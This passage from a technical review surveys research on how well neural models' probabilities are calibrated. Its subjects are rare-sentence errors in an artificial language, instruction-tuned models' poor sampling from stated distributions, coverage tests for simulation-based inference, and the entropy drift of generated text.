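They also tracked GPT2-medium's errors during training. By about the fifth pass through the data, its error on the training sentences had fallen almost to zero, for rare and common sentences alike. Its error on the test sentences never got that low, and the gap between rare and common test sentences stayed about the same. This difference is a sign that the model memorised the training sentences, because both sets came from the same language and a model that had learned the language would have had similar errors on both.

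A second experiment trained the models on 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total, without reusing any. As the models trained on more data, their errors shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the distribution. The transformers reduced their errors much more efficiently than the LSTM did.

The paper also reports perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, which roughly indicates how large the errors are. GPT2-medium's perplexity on new sentences was 25.4 after training on 1 million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million. That drop multiplies the typical probability of a 20-token sentence by about 26. But a GPT2-medium first trained on ordinary web text reached 20.9 with only 1 million sentences, so the model trained on 30 million must still have given a typical 20-token sentence at most about half its true probability.

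### Where the missing probability went

The models didn't give the most common sentences too much probability, so the excess had to be elsewhere. LeBrun and colleagues looked for it by making up to 30 random edits to each test sentence. Each edit swapped two tokens or deleted, inserted or replaced one. This gave 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. They scored these strings under both the true language and the GPT2-medium trained on 30 million sentences.

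The model gave unedited sentences too little probability, lightly edited ones about the right amount, and heavily edited ones too much. It also gave too much to strings of random tokens. Among strings with equal true probabilities, it still gave too little probability to those that came directly from the language and too much to those that resulted from many edits.

In this experiment, the model therefore overestimated the probability of rare strings only when they were ill-formed. Someone who measured only the probability the model gave to "rare text" could have missed both errors.

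Tiny overestimates on many ill-formed strings can add up, as they do for impossible words in Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing model. But the experiment measured errors string by string, so it doesn't show the total probability the model gave to ill-formed strings. One way to find out would be to sample from the trained model and score the samples under the true language.

In the last experiment, LeBrun and colleagues varied the language itself by sampling from the original network at four temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15. They trained a GPT2-medium on 1 million sentences from each resulting language. The errors were largest for the lowest-entropy language, in which fewer continuations are plausible. Perplexity showed the opposite trend, rising from 12 for the lowest-entropy language to 291 for the highest, because it includes the unpredictability of the language as well as the model's error.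 The pattern of errors fits the smoothing model, since mixing in a nearly uniform distribution distorts the true distribution less when it is already spread out.

### How far the result generalises

LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one, which could affect the results. Its sentences are often odd, such as one that gives a woman a husband named Elizabeth Bailey. The source network also assigns every string some probability, so even ill-formed strings are very unlikely rather than impossible. The researchers argue that real language may well be harder to learn, since their models had more trouble with the lower-entropy languages. They also repeated the main tests at a temperature of 1 with a source network pretrained on much more text. The model trained on its output again underestimated the probability of genuine sentences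 and overestimated that of random strings.

The small scale of the experiments is a more serious limit on applying the result to current models. The largest model, GPT2-large, has fewer than a billion parameters, and 30 million sentences is a tiny amount of text by current standards. Models with a lower log loss on the same language must have a smaller average shortfall. It is not known whether the remaining error would still fall mostly on rare sentences, and no close replication with much larger models seems to have appeared by late 2026.

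Recent experiments with simpler sources support parts of the result. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, describes how the training algorithm can make a model assign too little probability to rare tokens. At each training step, log loss pushes a token's score down slightly if the token is absent from the batch and up strongly if it is present. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Adam and RMSProp, two widely used alternatives, divide each push by a running average of the size of that token's recent pushes. This average is highest just after the token appears, so it shrinks the upward push. It then decays while the token is absent, which makes the downward pushes larger. The pushes therefore balance at a probability below the true frequency, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change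 that probability.

For a very rare token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of predicted to true probability under RMSProp as

$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the running average decays. The ratio is 0.77 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.03 at $\kappa = 10$. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens arriving at random, the bias was larger than the formula predicts once $\kappa$ was well above 1. Near $\kappa = 5$, the typical ratio was about 0.03 instead of 0.22. Plain gradient descent had almost no bias in the same simulation.

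This mechanism probably explains little of what LeBrun and colleagues found. They used Adam with batches of 128 sentences, which is perhaps 2,500 tokens. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 2.5 million. The mechanism also doesn't explain the excess on ill-formed strings, which consist mostly of ordinary tokens in the wrong order.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, give a reason to be careful about linking rarity to error. They generated strings with probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move between states with known probabilities. Rare features of such a language often differ from common ones in other ways, such as the length of the strings they appear in. The researchers therefore devised a sampling method that sets exactly how often a feature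 occurs in the training data without changing the machine, and compared the results with those from the usual approach, in which other properties vary with the count.

The two approaches gave different curves in all their experiments. In one, which used many randomly generated machines, the usual approach reversed the trend. The rarity result in the artificial-language experiment comes from the usual approach, so it shows that rare sentences had larger errors but not that rarity caused them.

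More occurrences don't always remove an error either. One of the automata generates strings in which the number of b's must be odd, a rule known to be difficult for transformers. As the number of training examples grew, the transformer's KL divergence on this part of the language levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. In the artificial language, the transformers had done better than the LSTM, so neither design is better at rare structure in general.

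Results look more favourable in two studies with probabilistic grammars, which build sentences by applying rules with known probabilities. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), a transformer's output probabilities closely matched those of a simple grammar after it read a sequence generated by that grammar. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a small transformer still gave the right distribution for the next part of a sentence as the opening got longer, but failed when the opening had very deep nesting, which the grammar rarely produces. Both results are compatible with large errors in the tail, because KL divergence weights each outcome by how often it happens.

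### Sampling from a distribution in the prompt

The models in these experiments had to learn the probabilities from samples. Researchers can instead state the distribution in the prompt, for example by asking for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. If the frequencies of A and B over many separate requests don't match those probabilities, the cause can't be a lack of information about them.

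Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used this test to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests. They measured the error by total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 if two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The researchers used five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. They asked each model 200 times per target. The mean distances were:

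| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A perfect sampler would have a mean distance of about 0.04 on this test, because 200 draws rarely match the target exactly. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have a mean distance of 0.54. The instruction-tuned Qwen model also scored 0.54, and its distances on the individual targets match those of a model that never varies its answer. The base models were much better but still far from accurate, and all three did badly on the two uneven five-option targets. Instruction tuning didn't always make results worse, since it reduced Llama's distance on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

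The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts, while the instruction-tuned models saw none. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompts, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added different multiples of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen, the mean distance rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times the difference. The prompts may therefore account for some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.54, but most of it comes from the weights.

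The distance also grew with each stage of tuning in OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of the Qwen base model with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.17.

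The Qwen models' distributions are wrong mainly because they have too little spread, but this may not explain every case. The most likely answers in the five targets have an average probability of 46%. With the full weight difference and the fixed prompt, the tuned Qwen model assigned an average of 85% to its own most likely answer. After its first tuning stage, OLMo-2 assigned only 48% to its most likely answer, close to the correct 46%, yet its mean distance was 0.32. It must have assigned the most probability to the wrong options, or been too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others.

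When asked to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. The two answers' log probabilities differed by 14.75 nats, which means the odds were about 2.5 million to one in favor of A instead of 7 to 3. Restoring the 7-to-3 odds would require a sampling temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. In the report's terms, the model's distribution was overconfident and under-forecast B.

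The same model, GPT-4o, could write out the probabilities correctly. When Jang and colleagues drew answers from those written probabilities with an ordinary random number generator, the mean distance was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model picked the answers itself. Lists of 20 answers in a single response were just as accurate, but they came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing at random.

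The problem also affects simulated surveys, in which researchers ask a model to answer questions as if it were many different people. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question tested. Across 100 questions, the mean distance between the simulated answers and those of real respondents was 0.46. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion reduced this to 0.22.

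Five other instruction-tuned models had mean distances between 0.29 and 0.47 on the same five targets, with GPT-5.4 doing best. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. The comparison includes no public base versions of these models, so the evidence that tuning causes the problem comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

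### Training models to sample

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could restore the missing spread. They added a small set of weights to each of 12 models, mostly instruction-tuned and with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and trained those weights on requests for one random number from a named distribution. The training data covered 24 families of distributions, such as the normal and the exponential. They used another 12 families, including the Poisson and mixtures with up to four peaks, only for testing.

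The experiments compared two kinds of training. The "soft-target" method computes the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. If the allowed answers are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 80%. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 62.5% and 2 with probability 37.5%. The "hard-target" method draws random answers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary log loss. It needed about ten times as many training steps but worked about as well. This suggests that log loss does not itself make these models concentrate on one answer, since training with the same loss reduces the problem when the training answers have the right spread.

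Baldelli and colleagues measured error by the Wasserstein distance. They drew 1,000 answers per prompt, sorted them, and averaged how far each was from the matching quantile of the target. They then divided by the width of the target's central 90% range. For a normal target, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01 and a model that always answered with the median would score 0.24. The table gives the results for four of the models on the 12 families reserved for testing:

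| Model | Before | Soft-target training | Hard-target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Training typically produced a two- to fourfold improvement across all the models and both test sets, which also included new parameter settings for the 24 training families. The trained models still fell well short of perfect sampling. No sampling temperature gave the original models both as many valid answers and as good a fit as the trained models.

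The training also changed answers to requests that didn't name a distribution. Before training, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week. After training, its most common answer came up about 40% of the time, still far above one in seven. Eight of the 12 models gave a larger share of distinct answers to open-ended requests under both methods, but the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model gave a smaller share.

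After the training, scores on arithmetic word problems fell substantially overall, and the smaller models usually did worse on a combined test of general ability. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without any reasoning may have made the models less likely to write out the longer working that such problems need. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for most models, so the training didn't simply spread probability over the whole vocabulary.

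A model whose ordinary answers vary too little can still produce wildly improbable ones. Before the extra training, GPT-OSS-20B was asked for a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and once answered with a number of about $10^{31}$. Draws from that distribution exceed 10 only about once in 100 million times. This one answer raised the model's score on that prompt to about $10^{28}$, so the researchers summarise the results by the median across families.

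The method does little to improve calibration in the far tail. For continuous distributions, the training targets stop at the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and the method moves all the probability beyond them onto those two values. A model that learned its targets perfectly would never produce anything more extreme. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, one of the 24 training families, this removes the outcomes for which calibration is hardest to check.

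## Coverage tests on neural models of scientific simulators

Scientific simulators allow more realistic tests than artificial languages do. A program that simulates an epidemic takes parameters, such as an infection rate, and produces data, such as a map of who is ill. Scientists usually have the data and want to know which parameters could have produced them. In Bayesian statistics the answer is the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. It combines the prior, the distribution of the parameters before anyone sees the data, with the probability of the data under each parameter value. Most simulators involve too many random steps for anyone to compute that probability, but they are easy to run.

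Simulation-based inference learns from simulated examples. Researchers draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator on each draw, and train a network on the resulting pairs. In neural posterior estimation, the network outputs the posterior directly. In neural likelihood estimation, it learns the distribution of the data given the parameters. In neural ratio estimation, it learns how much more probable the data are under given parameters than on average. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older method, uses no network and keeps the parameters whose simulated data come closest to the real data.

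Researchers choose the parameters behind each simulated dataset, so they can count how often an estimated region contains them. They use this test because they usually can't compute the true posterior and check an estimate against it value by value, as LeBrun and colleagues did for sentences.

### Expected coverage

Interval coverage extends to several parameters at once through highest-density regions. The 90% highest-density region is the smallest region that holds 90% of the estimated posterior's probability. Its expected coverage is

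$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in R_{90}(x)\}\right],$$

where $R_{90}(x)$ is the region that the estimator gives for data $x$. The tester draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and checks whether the region contains those parameters. The share of successes over many repetitions estimates the expected coverage.

Suppose a parameter has a standard normal prior, and the simulator adds standard normal noise to it to produce the output $x$. The exact posterior is a normal distribution with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation 0.71. The table compares this posterior with three other distributions. Information gain is the average log density that a distribution assigns to the true parameter, minus the average log density that the prior assigns to it.

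| Answer | Width of 90% region | Expected coverage | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.33 | 90% | 0.35 |
| Too narrow: mean $x/2$, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.64 | 76% | 0.19 |
| Too wide: mean $x/2$, standard deviation 1 | 3.29 | 98% | 0.25 |
| The prior, whatever the data | 3.29 | 90% | 0 |

The prior has perfect coverage for the same reason that the climatological forecaster is calibrated.

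### Seven benchmarks

The main evidence on coverage comes from a study by Hermans and colleagues that first appeared in 2021 as *Averting A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*. Five of its seven benchmarks are a queue, a predator–prey model, an epidemic on a grid, particle collisions, and SLCP, an artificial problem whose posterior has a complicated shape. The other two come from astronomy and involve inferring the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves and the mass of dark matter particles from streams of stars.

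The researchers compared amortized methods, which train one network for all possible datasets, with methods that start afresh for each dataset. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and measured coverage at levels from 5% to 95%. They tested the amortized methods on at least 5,000 cases, so a measured coverage of 90% varies by chance by only about 0.4 percentage points. The other methods need a new round of inference for every test case, so the researchers used 300 cases, which raises the chance variation to 1.7 points. Even with 300 cases, evaluating one of these methods on the five non-astronomical problems took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

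Every method produced regions that were too small in at least some settings. The shortfalls in coverage tended to be worst with few simulations, but a large number of simulations didn't guarantee adequate coverage. The size of the shortfalls is hard to state precisely because the paper presents coverage as curves without exact figures.

Amortized methods tended to have higher coverage, which is surprising because the non-amortized methods use all their simulations for a single dataset. Hermans and colleagues suggest an explanation for the sequential methods, which use each round's estimate to choose the next round's simulations. If an early estimate wrongly gives some parameter values too little probability, later rounds rarely run simulations with them, so the network gets little data that could correct the error.

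The coverage of ABC also fell short, even though it compared the full data rather than a lossy summary. ABC is exact only if every accepted simulation matches the data perfectly. With a looser threshold, the distribution of accepted parameters can shift away from the true posterior.

### Is too wide the safer error?

Hermans and colleagues conclude that estimators should be conservative, erring towards regions that are too large. Delaunoy bases this preference on Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories, and reasons that refuting a true theory is therefore worse than failing to refute a false one. In dark matter research, for example, a posterior that is too narrow could wrongly rule out warm dark matter and discourage physicists from looking for it.

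The argument is convincing when scientists use regions only to rule values out, but coverage alone is not a sufficient goal. An estimator that always returns the prior is conservative, but nobody learns anything from it. A conservative posterior can be even worse than the prior. In the example above, a posterior with a standard deviation of 1.5 around $x/2$ has more than 99.9% coverage at the 90% level, but its information gain is slightly negative. Hermans and colleagues accept that a full evaluation should also measure information gain.

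Expected coverage is also an average over the prior, so a conservative estimator can still be overconfident for the dataset a scientist cares about. Expected coverage also depends on the scale on which the parameter is expressed. A nonlinear transformation of the parameter affects it, although a change of units does not. In Delaunoy's example, a parameter's 95% highest-density region runs from −1.95 to 1.95. For the exponential of that parameter, the region runs from 0.03 to 5.23, but converting the original endpoints gives 0.14 and 7.02. The two regions contain different parameter values, so an approximate posterior can be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. Delaunoy recommends choosing a scale on which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain.

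### Averaging and balancing

The simplest remedy is to average the posteriors of several separately trained networks, though this requires extra training. Hermans and colleagues found that ensembles of five consistently had higher coverage than their average member, but some were still overconfident. Averaging loses no information relative to the average member, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Training each member on a random resample of the simulations did not always help, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

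Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, changed the training objective instead. Ordinary ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs, in which the parameters produced the data, from shuffled pairs, in which they did not. If the classifier gives a pair a probability $\hat d$ of being real, the estimated posterior density is the prior density times $\hat d/(1-\hat d)$. The balanced version adds the penalty

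$$\lambda\left(\text{average } \hat d \text{ on real pairs} + \text{average } \hat d \text{ on shuffled pairs} - 1\right)^2.$$

The ideal classifier satisfies this condition exactly, so the penalty doesn't change the best possible solution. Delaunoy and colleagues also prove that for any balanced classifier, the ratio of the ideal probability $d$ to $\hat d$ averages at least 1 over real pairs. They interpret this to mean that balanced classifiers tend to be less confident than the ideal one.

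That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a few real pairs with a tiny $\hat d$ can raise the average on their own. Suppose a parameter is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the data equal the parameter 75% of the time. The ideal classifier gives matching pairs 0.6 and mismatched pairs 0.33. A classifier that gives them 0.794 and 0.01 is also balanced, but after normalisation its posterior puts 99.7% probability on the value that matches the data. The ordinary part of the training loss would penalise such a classifier heavily, so training is unlikely to produce it, but the evidence for balancing has to come from experiments.

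In those experiments, averaged over five training runs, balanced estimators were conservative on every benchmark and at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, while ordinary ratio estimators were often overconfident. Balancing lowered the average log density of the true parameters, but the gap closed as the number of simulations grew.

On the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimator became conservative when the penalty strength $\lambda$ reached about 25. From about 1,000, the classifier started to assign every pair a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the condition trivially and makes the estimated posterior equal to the prior. Delaunoy and colleagues recommend a default of 100.

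### Penalising poor coverage directly

Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, put coverage itself into the training objective. For each simulated pair, they estimate the share of the posterior's probability that lies at parameter values with a lower density than the true ones. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1 if the estimator has the right coverage at every level. If the estimator is overconfident, too many are close to 0. The method sorts the shares $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$ in a batch of training examples and adds a multiple of

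$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{i}{N} - a_i\right)^2$$

to the usual log loss. Another version penalises only overconfidence. The log loss is essential because the prior minimises the coverage penalty too. On six benchmarks, the results matched or improved on earlier methods in both coverage and the log density of the true parameters, at a moderate computational cost.

Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2025), in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, argue that training can't reliably enforce calibration from small batches, because calibration is a property of the whole distribution of cases. In a batch of 256, the measured coverage of a calibrated 90% region varies by about 2 percentage points by chance. They correct the classifier after training instead. They also found that ordinary ratio estimation could put the peak of the likelihood in the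 wrong place, which widening the region does not fix.

### Very few simulations

When a simulator takes a lot of computation to run, many different networks fit the few available simulations equally well, and choosing one of them hides that uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks, weighted by how plausible each network is given the data. This requires a prior over the network weights, and standard choices don't give calibrated posteriors before training. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, tuned this prior so that the untrained average is close to the prior over the simulator's parameters. The estimator starts out calibrated and uninformative, and becomes sharper as simulations are added.

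In Delaunoy's tests on four benchmarks, these networks were conservative or only slightly overconfident, even with as few as about ten simulations. However, their predictions were much less informative, and they could need a few orders of magnitude more simulations to match the log density of ordinary networks. Reducing the weight prior's influence to a hundredth of its normal level recovered much of the lost information but allowed more overconfidence.

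The compromise worked well on a cosmology problem in which each simulation takes roughly 800 hours of processor time. With few simulations, a single network could be overconfident, while the Bayesian version was conservative and assigned higher density to the true parameters. The test set had only 200 simulations, too few to detect small coverage errors.

### Correcting the regions afterwards

A scientist who needs only regions can keep the posterior unchanged and adjust the level reported for them. In the worked example, the 98% regions of the overly narrow posterior have exactly 90% coverage, so the scientist can report them as 90% regions. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee for finite samples, but only for coverage averaged over all datasets.

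In *CP4SBI*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to the right coverage for each dataset. One version uses a decision tree to group datasets on which the estimator makes similar errors, and sets a separate density cutoff for each group. Another ranks the true parameters' density within the estimated posterior for their dataset, then applies one cutoff to the ranks.

The researchers used ten benchmarks that have samples from the true posterior, so they could measure coverage separately for each dataset. With a normalizing flow as the estimator and 10,000 simulations, 2,000 of them reserved for the correction, both versions beat the existing methods on eight benchmarks. A single density cutoff for all datasets did better on the predator–prey model. With 2,000 simulations in total, the tree version was no better than the single cutoff, probably because its groups contained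 too few cases.

### Newer estimators

Recent estimators are often close to calibrated on standard problems, but they can still be overconfident. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trains one model that can both infer parameters from data and predict data from parameters. With 30,000 simulations per task, its posterior intervals had roughly the right coverage on most benchmarks. They were clearly too narrow on a version of SLCP with 92 added columns of heavy-tailed noise, which the model also had to learn to generate. Its intervals for predicted data were too wide on the predator–prey and epidemic models.

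Applied work reports similar results. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), the estimator was well calibrated for three parameters and overconfident for a fourth, and calibration improved as the number of simulations increased from 3,000 to 30,000. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) reports coverage slightly below the stated level for all three parameters of a damped oscillator. That test used 200 cases, so the measured coverage has an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points at the 90% level. The same cases were used for all three parameters, so the three results may not be independent.

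### When the simulator is wrong

All these tests use data from the simulator, so they can't detect a mismatch between the simulator and the world. Suppose the real noise in the worked example has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The 90% regions of the exact posterior under the simulator still contain the true parameter in 90% of simulated cases, but in only 70% of real cases.

Neural estimators have a further problem when the simulator is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting reproduces the real process, because real data can then look unlike anything in the training set. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes how the network must extrapolate when the real data lie in the extreme tail of the simulated data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a coastal flood model based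 on historical storms. Given data from a rare Category 5 hurricane, a network could confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge.

Classical sampling methods that evaluate the likelihood fail more predictably than neural estimators. With enough data, as *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains, they converge to the parameters that bring the simulator closest to the real process in KL divergence, but a neural estimator may not find those parameters.

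*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) uses a neural network to fit a radio-channel simulator, known to be wrong, to 100 real measurements. Refining the network's output with a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) markedly improved predictions of the data. This test did not measure coverage, which would require knowing the true parameters.

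### Plausible values cut off

An overconfident posterior gives too little probability to plausible parameter values, which is the opposite error from placing mass outside the support. In one of Delaunoy's examples on SLCP, the 95% region of an ordinary network trained on few simulations excluded most of the values that were plausible under networks trained on many simulations.

The remedies can make a posterior too wide. In the worked example, the true parameter exceeds $x/2$ by more than 2 in 0.23% of cases. The narrow posterior assigns this event a probability of 0.003%, about 74 times too low, and the wide one assigns it 2.3%, about ten times too high. A conservative posterior is therefore less likely to rule out values wrongly, but it can overstate the probability of extreme values.

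Coverage tests that stop at the 95% level would barely detect probability assigned to impossible values, such as Model C's flat floor. An estimator that cuts off plausible values could therefore also spread 1% of its probability over impossible ones undetected.

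## Comparing generated text with human text

To check a language model's probabilities on English text, researchers can compare its average log loss on text that people wrote with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generates. They can't check the probabilities one sentence at a time, the way LeBrun and colleagues did with their artificial language, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

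### Entropy calibration

The entropy calibration error, as Cao and colleagues define it, is

$$H(q) - L(p, q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the model $q$ and $L(p, q)$ is its log loss on human text, which comes from the unknown distribution $p$. A positive error means that the model is underconfident, and a negative error means that it is overconfident.

A model's log loss on human text equals the entropy of that text plus the model's KL divergence from the human distribution. If an imperfect model has zero calibration error, meaning that the entropy of its generated text equals its log loss on human text, then its text is slightly less predictable than human text, by an amount equal to that KL divergence.

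Zero error is a weak requirement, like the minimal definition of calibration for rain, because it concerns only averages. Suppose only two words can come next in some context, each with probability 50%, and a model gives them 60% and 26% and puts the other 14% on a word that never occurs there. The model's entropy and log loss are both 0.93 nats, so its error is zero, even though it has off-support mass and gives one of the two possible words about half its true probability. A nonzero error shows that the model's distribution is wrong, but not where the probability is misplaced.

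Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) were the first to make this comparison, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They had four models each generate many 700-word texts and measured the entropy of the last word. The entropy was too high for all four models. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, a gap of 0.95 nats per word. The smallest gap was 0.21 nats, for a transformer trained on news text. The GPT-2 figure for human text comes from *New York Times* articles because OpenAI had not released the model's validation data.

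### How errors accumulate

Researchers measure log loss by having the model predict each token from the human text before it. During generation, the model predicts each token from its own earlier output, so one bad token can affect everything after it.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad token at each step. The chance of at least one bad token is about 10% in 100 tokens and

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

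in 1,000 tokens. If a bad token permanently raises the entropy of later tokens by 4 nats, the average entropy is about 0.4 nats too high at token 100 and 2.5 nats too high at token 1,000. The model's log loss on human text is only 0.001 nats higher than if it never produced bad tokens. A developer who watched only the log loss would have no reason to worry.

Braverman and colleagues proved a limit on this drift. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's KL divergence from human text per word, $T$ the length of the passage and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. The average entropy per word can then differ from the log loss by at most

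$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

The result applies after mixing the model with a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random passages, so that no passage has a probability too close to zero.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and passages of 1,000 words, a divergence of one millionth of a nat limits the gap to about 0.5 nats. A divergence of 0.001 gives a limit of 15 nats, which is useless because the entropy can't exceed $\log 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats. The limit is weak because a small divergence can produce a large gap, not because of how it was proved. Braverman and colleagues describe a model with a $1/T$ chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. For 1,000-word passages, this is the 0.1% case again, with the largest possible jump in entropy. If the normal entropy is 3 nats per word, the model's average entropy over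 the passage is about 2.9 nats too high.

### Measurements on 19 models

Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models drift less. They used 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The human text consisted of Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each model was given the first 128 tokens of 5,000 examples per dataset, along with the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated a continuation of each. The samples were at most 1,024 tokens long.

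The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while the models' entropy rose with length and ended well above the log loss. The entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on prose, but more slowly in larger models on code.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of model size by fitting a rule in which the calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some power. An exponent of zero would mean that size makes no difference. Across the families, the exponent was around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model with ten times as many parameters had an error about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. The table lists the fitted exponents beside those that the researchers predicted from each dataset's word frequencies, using the power-law argument about items seen once.

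| Dataset | Power-law exponent of word frequencies | Predicted | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Code improved faster than prose, as predicted, but this is modest support for the theory behind the prediction. The two prose datasets behaved alike, so the comparison has little more than two data points, and Cao and colleagues say it needs more datasets. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia articles, because probabilities that follow a power law with an exponent below 1 can't sum to 1 over an unlimited vocabulary.

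Another problem is that the theory is about the amount of training data, while the measurements are about the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but Pythia's developers trained every model size in the family on the same data.

It is also unclear why the newer families improved more with size. Cao and colleagues suspect a change in the training data, especially a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. They couldn't test this because the developers of three of the four families haven't published the details.

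Individual passages vary a lot around the average error. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts by entropy and found that those with the most and the least entropy scored worst on an automatic measure of similarity to human text. For Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest-entropy excerpts included a list of invented tropical storms and a passage that looks like a memorised encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. The highest-entropy excerpts included strings of broken code and symbols. A model with too much entropy on average can therefore still produce many passages with too little.

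### Truncation

The usual remedy for drift is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least *p*.
- Threshold rules keep every token above some probability. In min-*p* sampling, the threshold is a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

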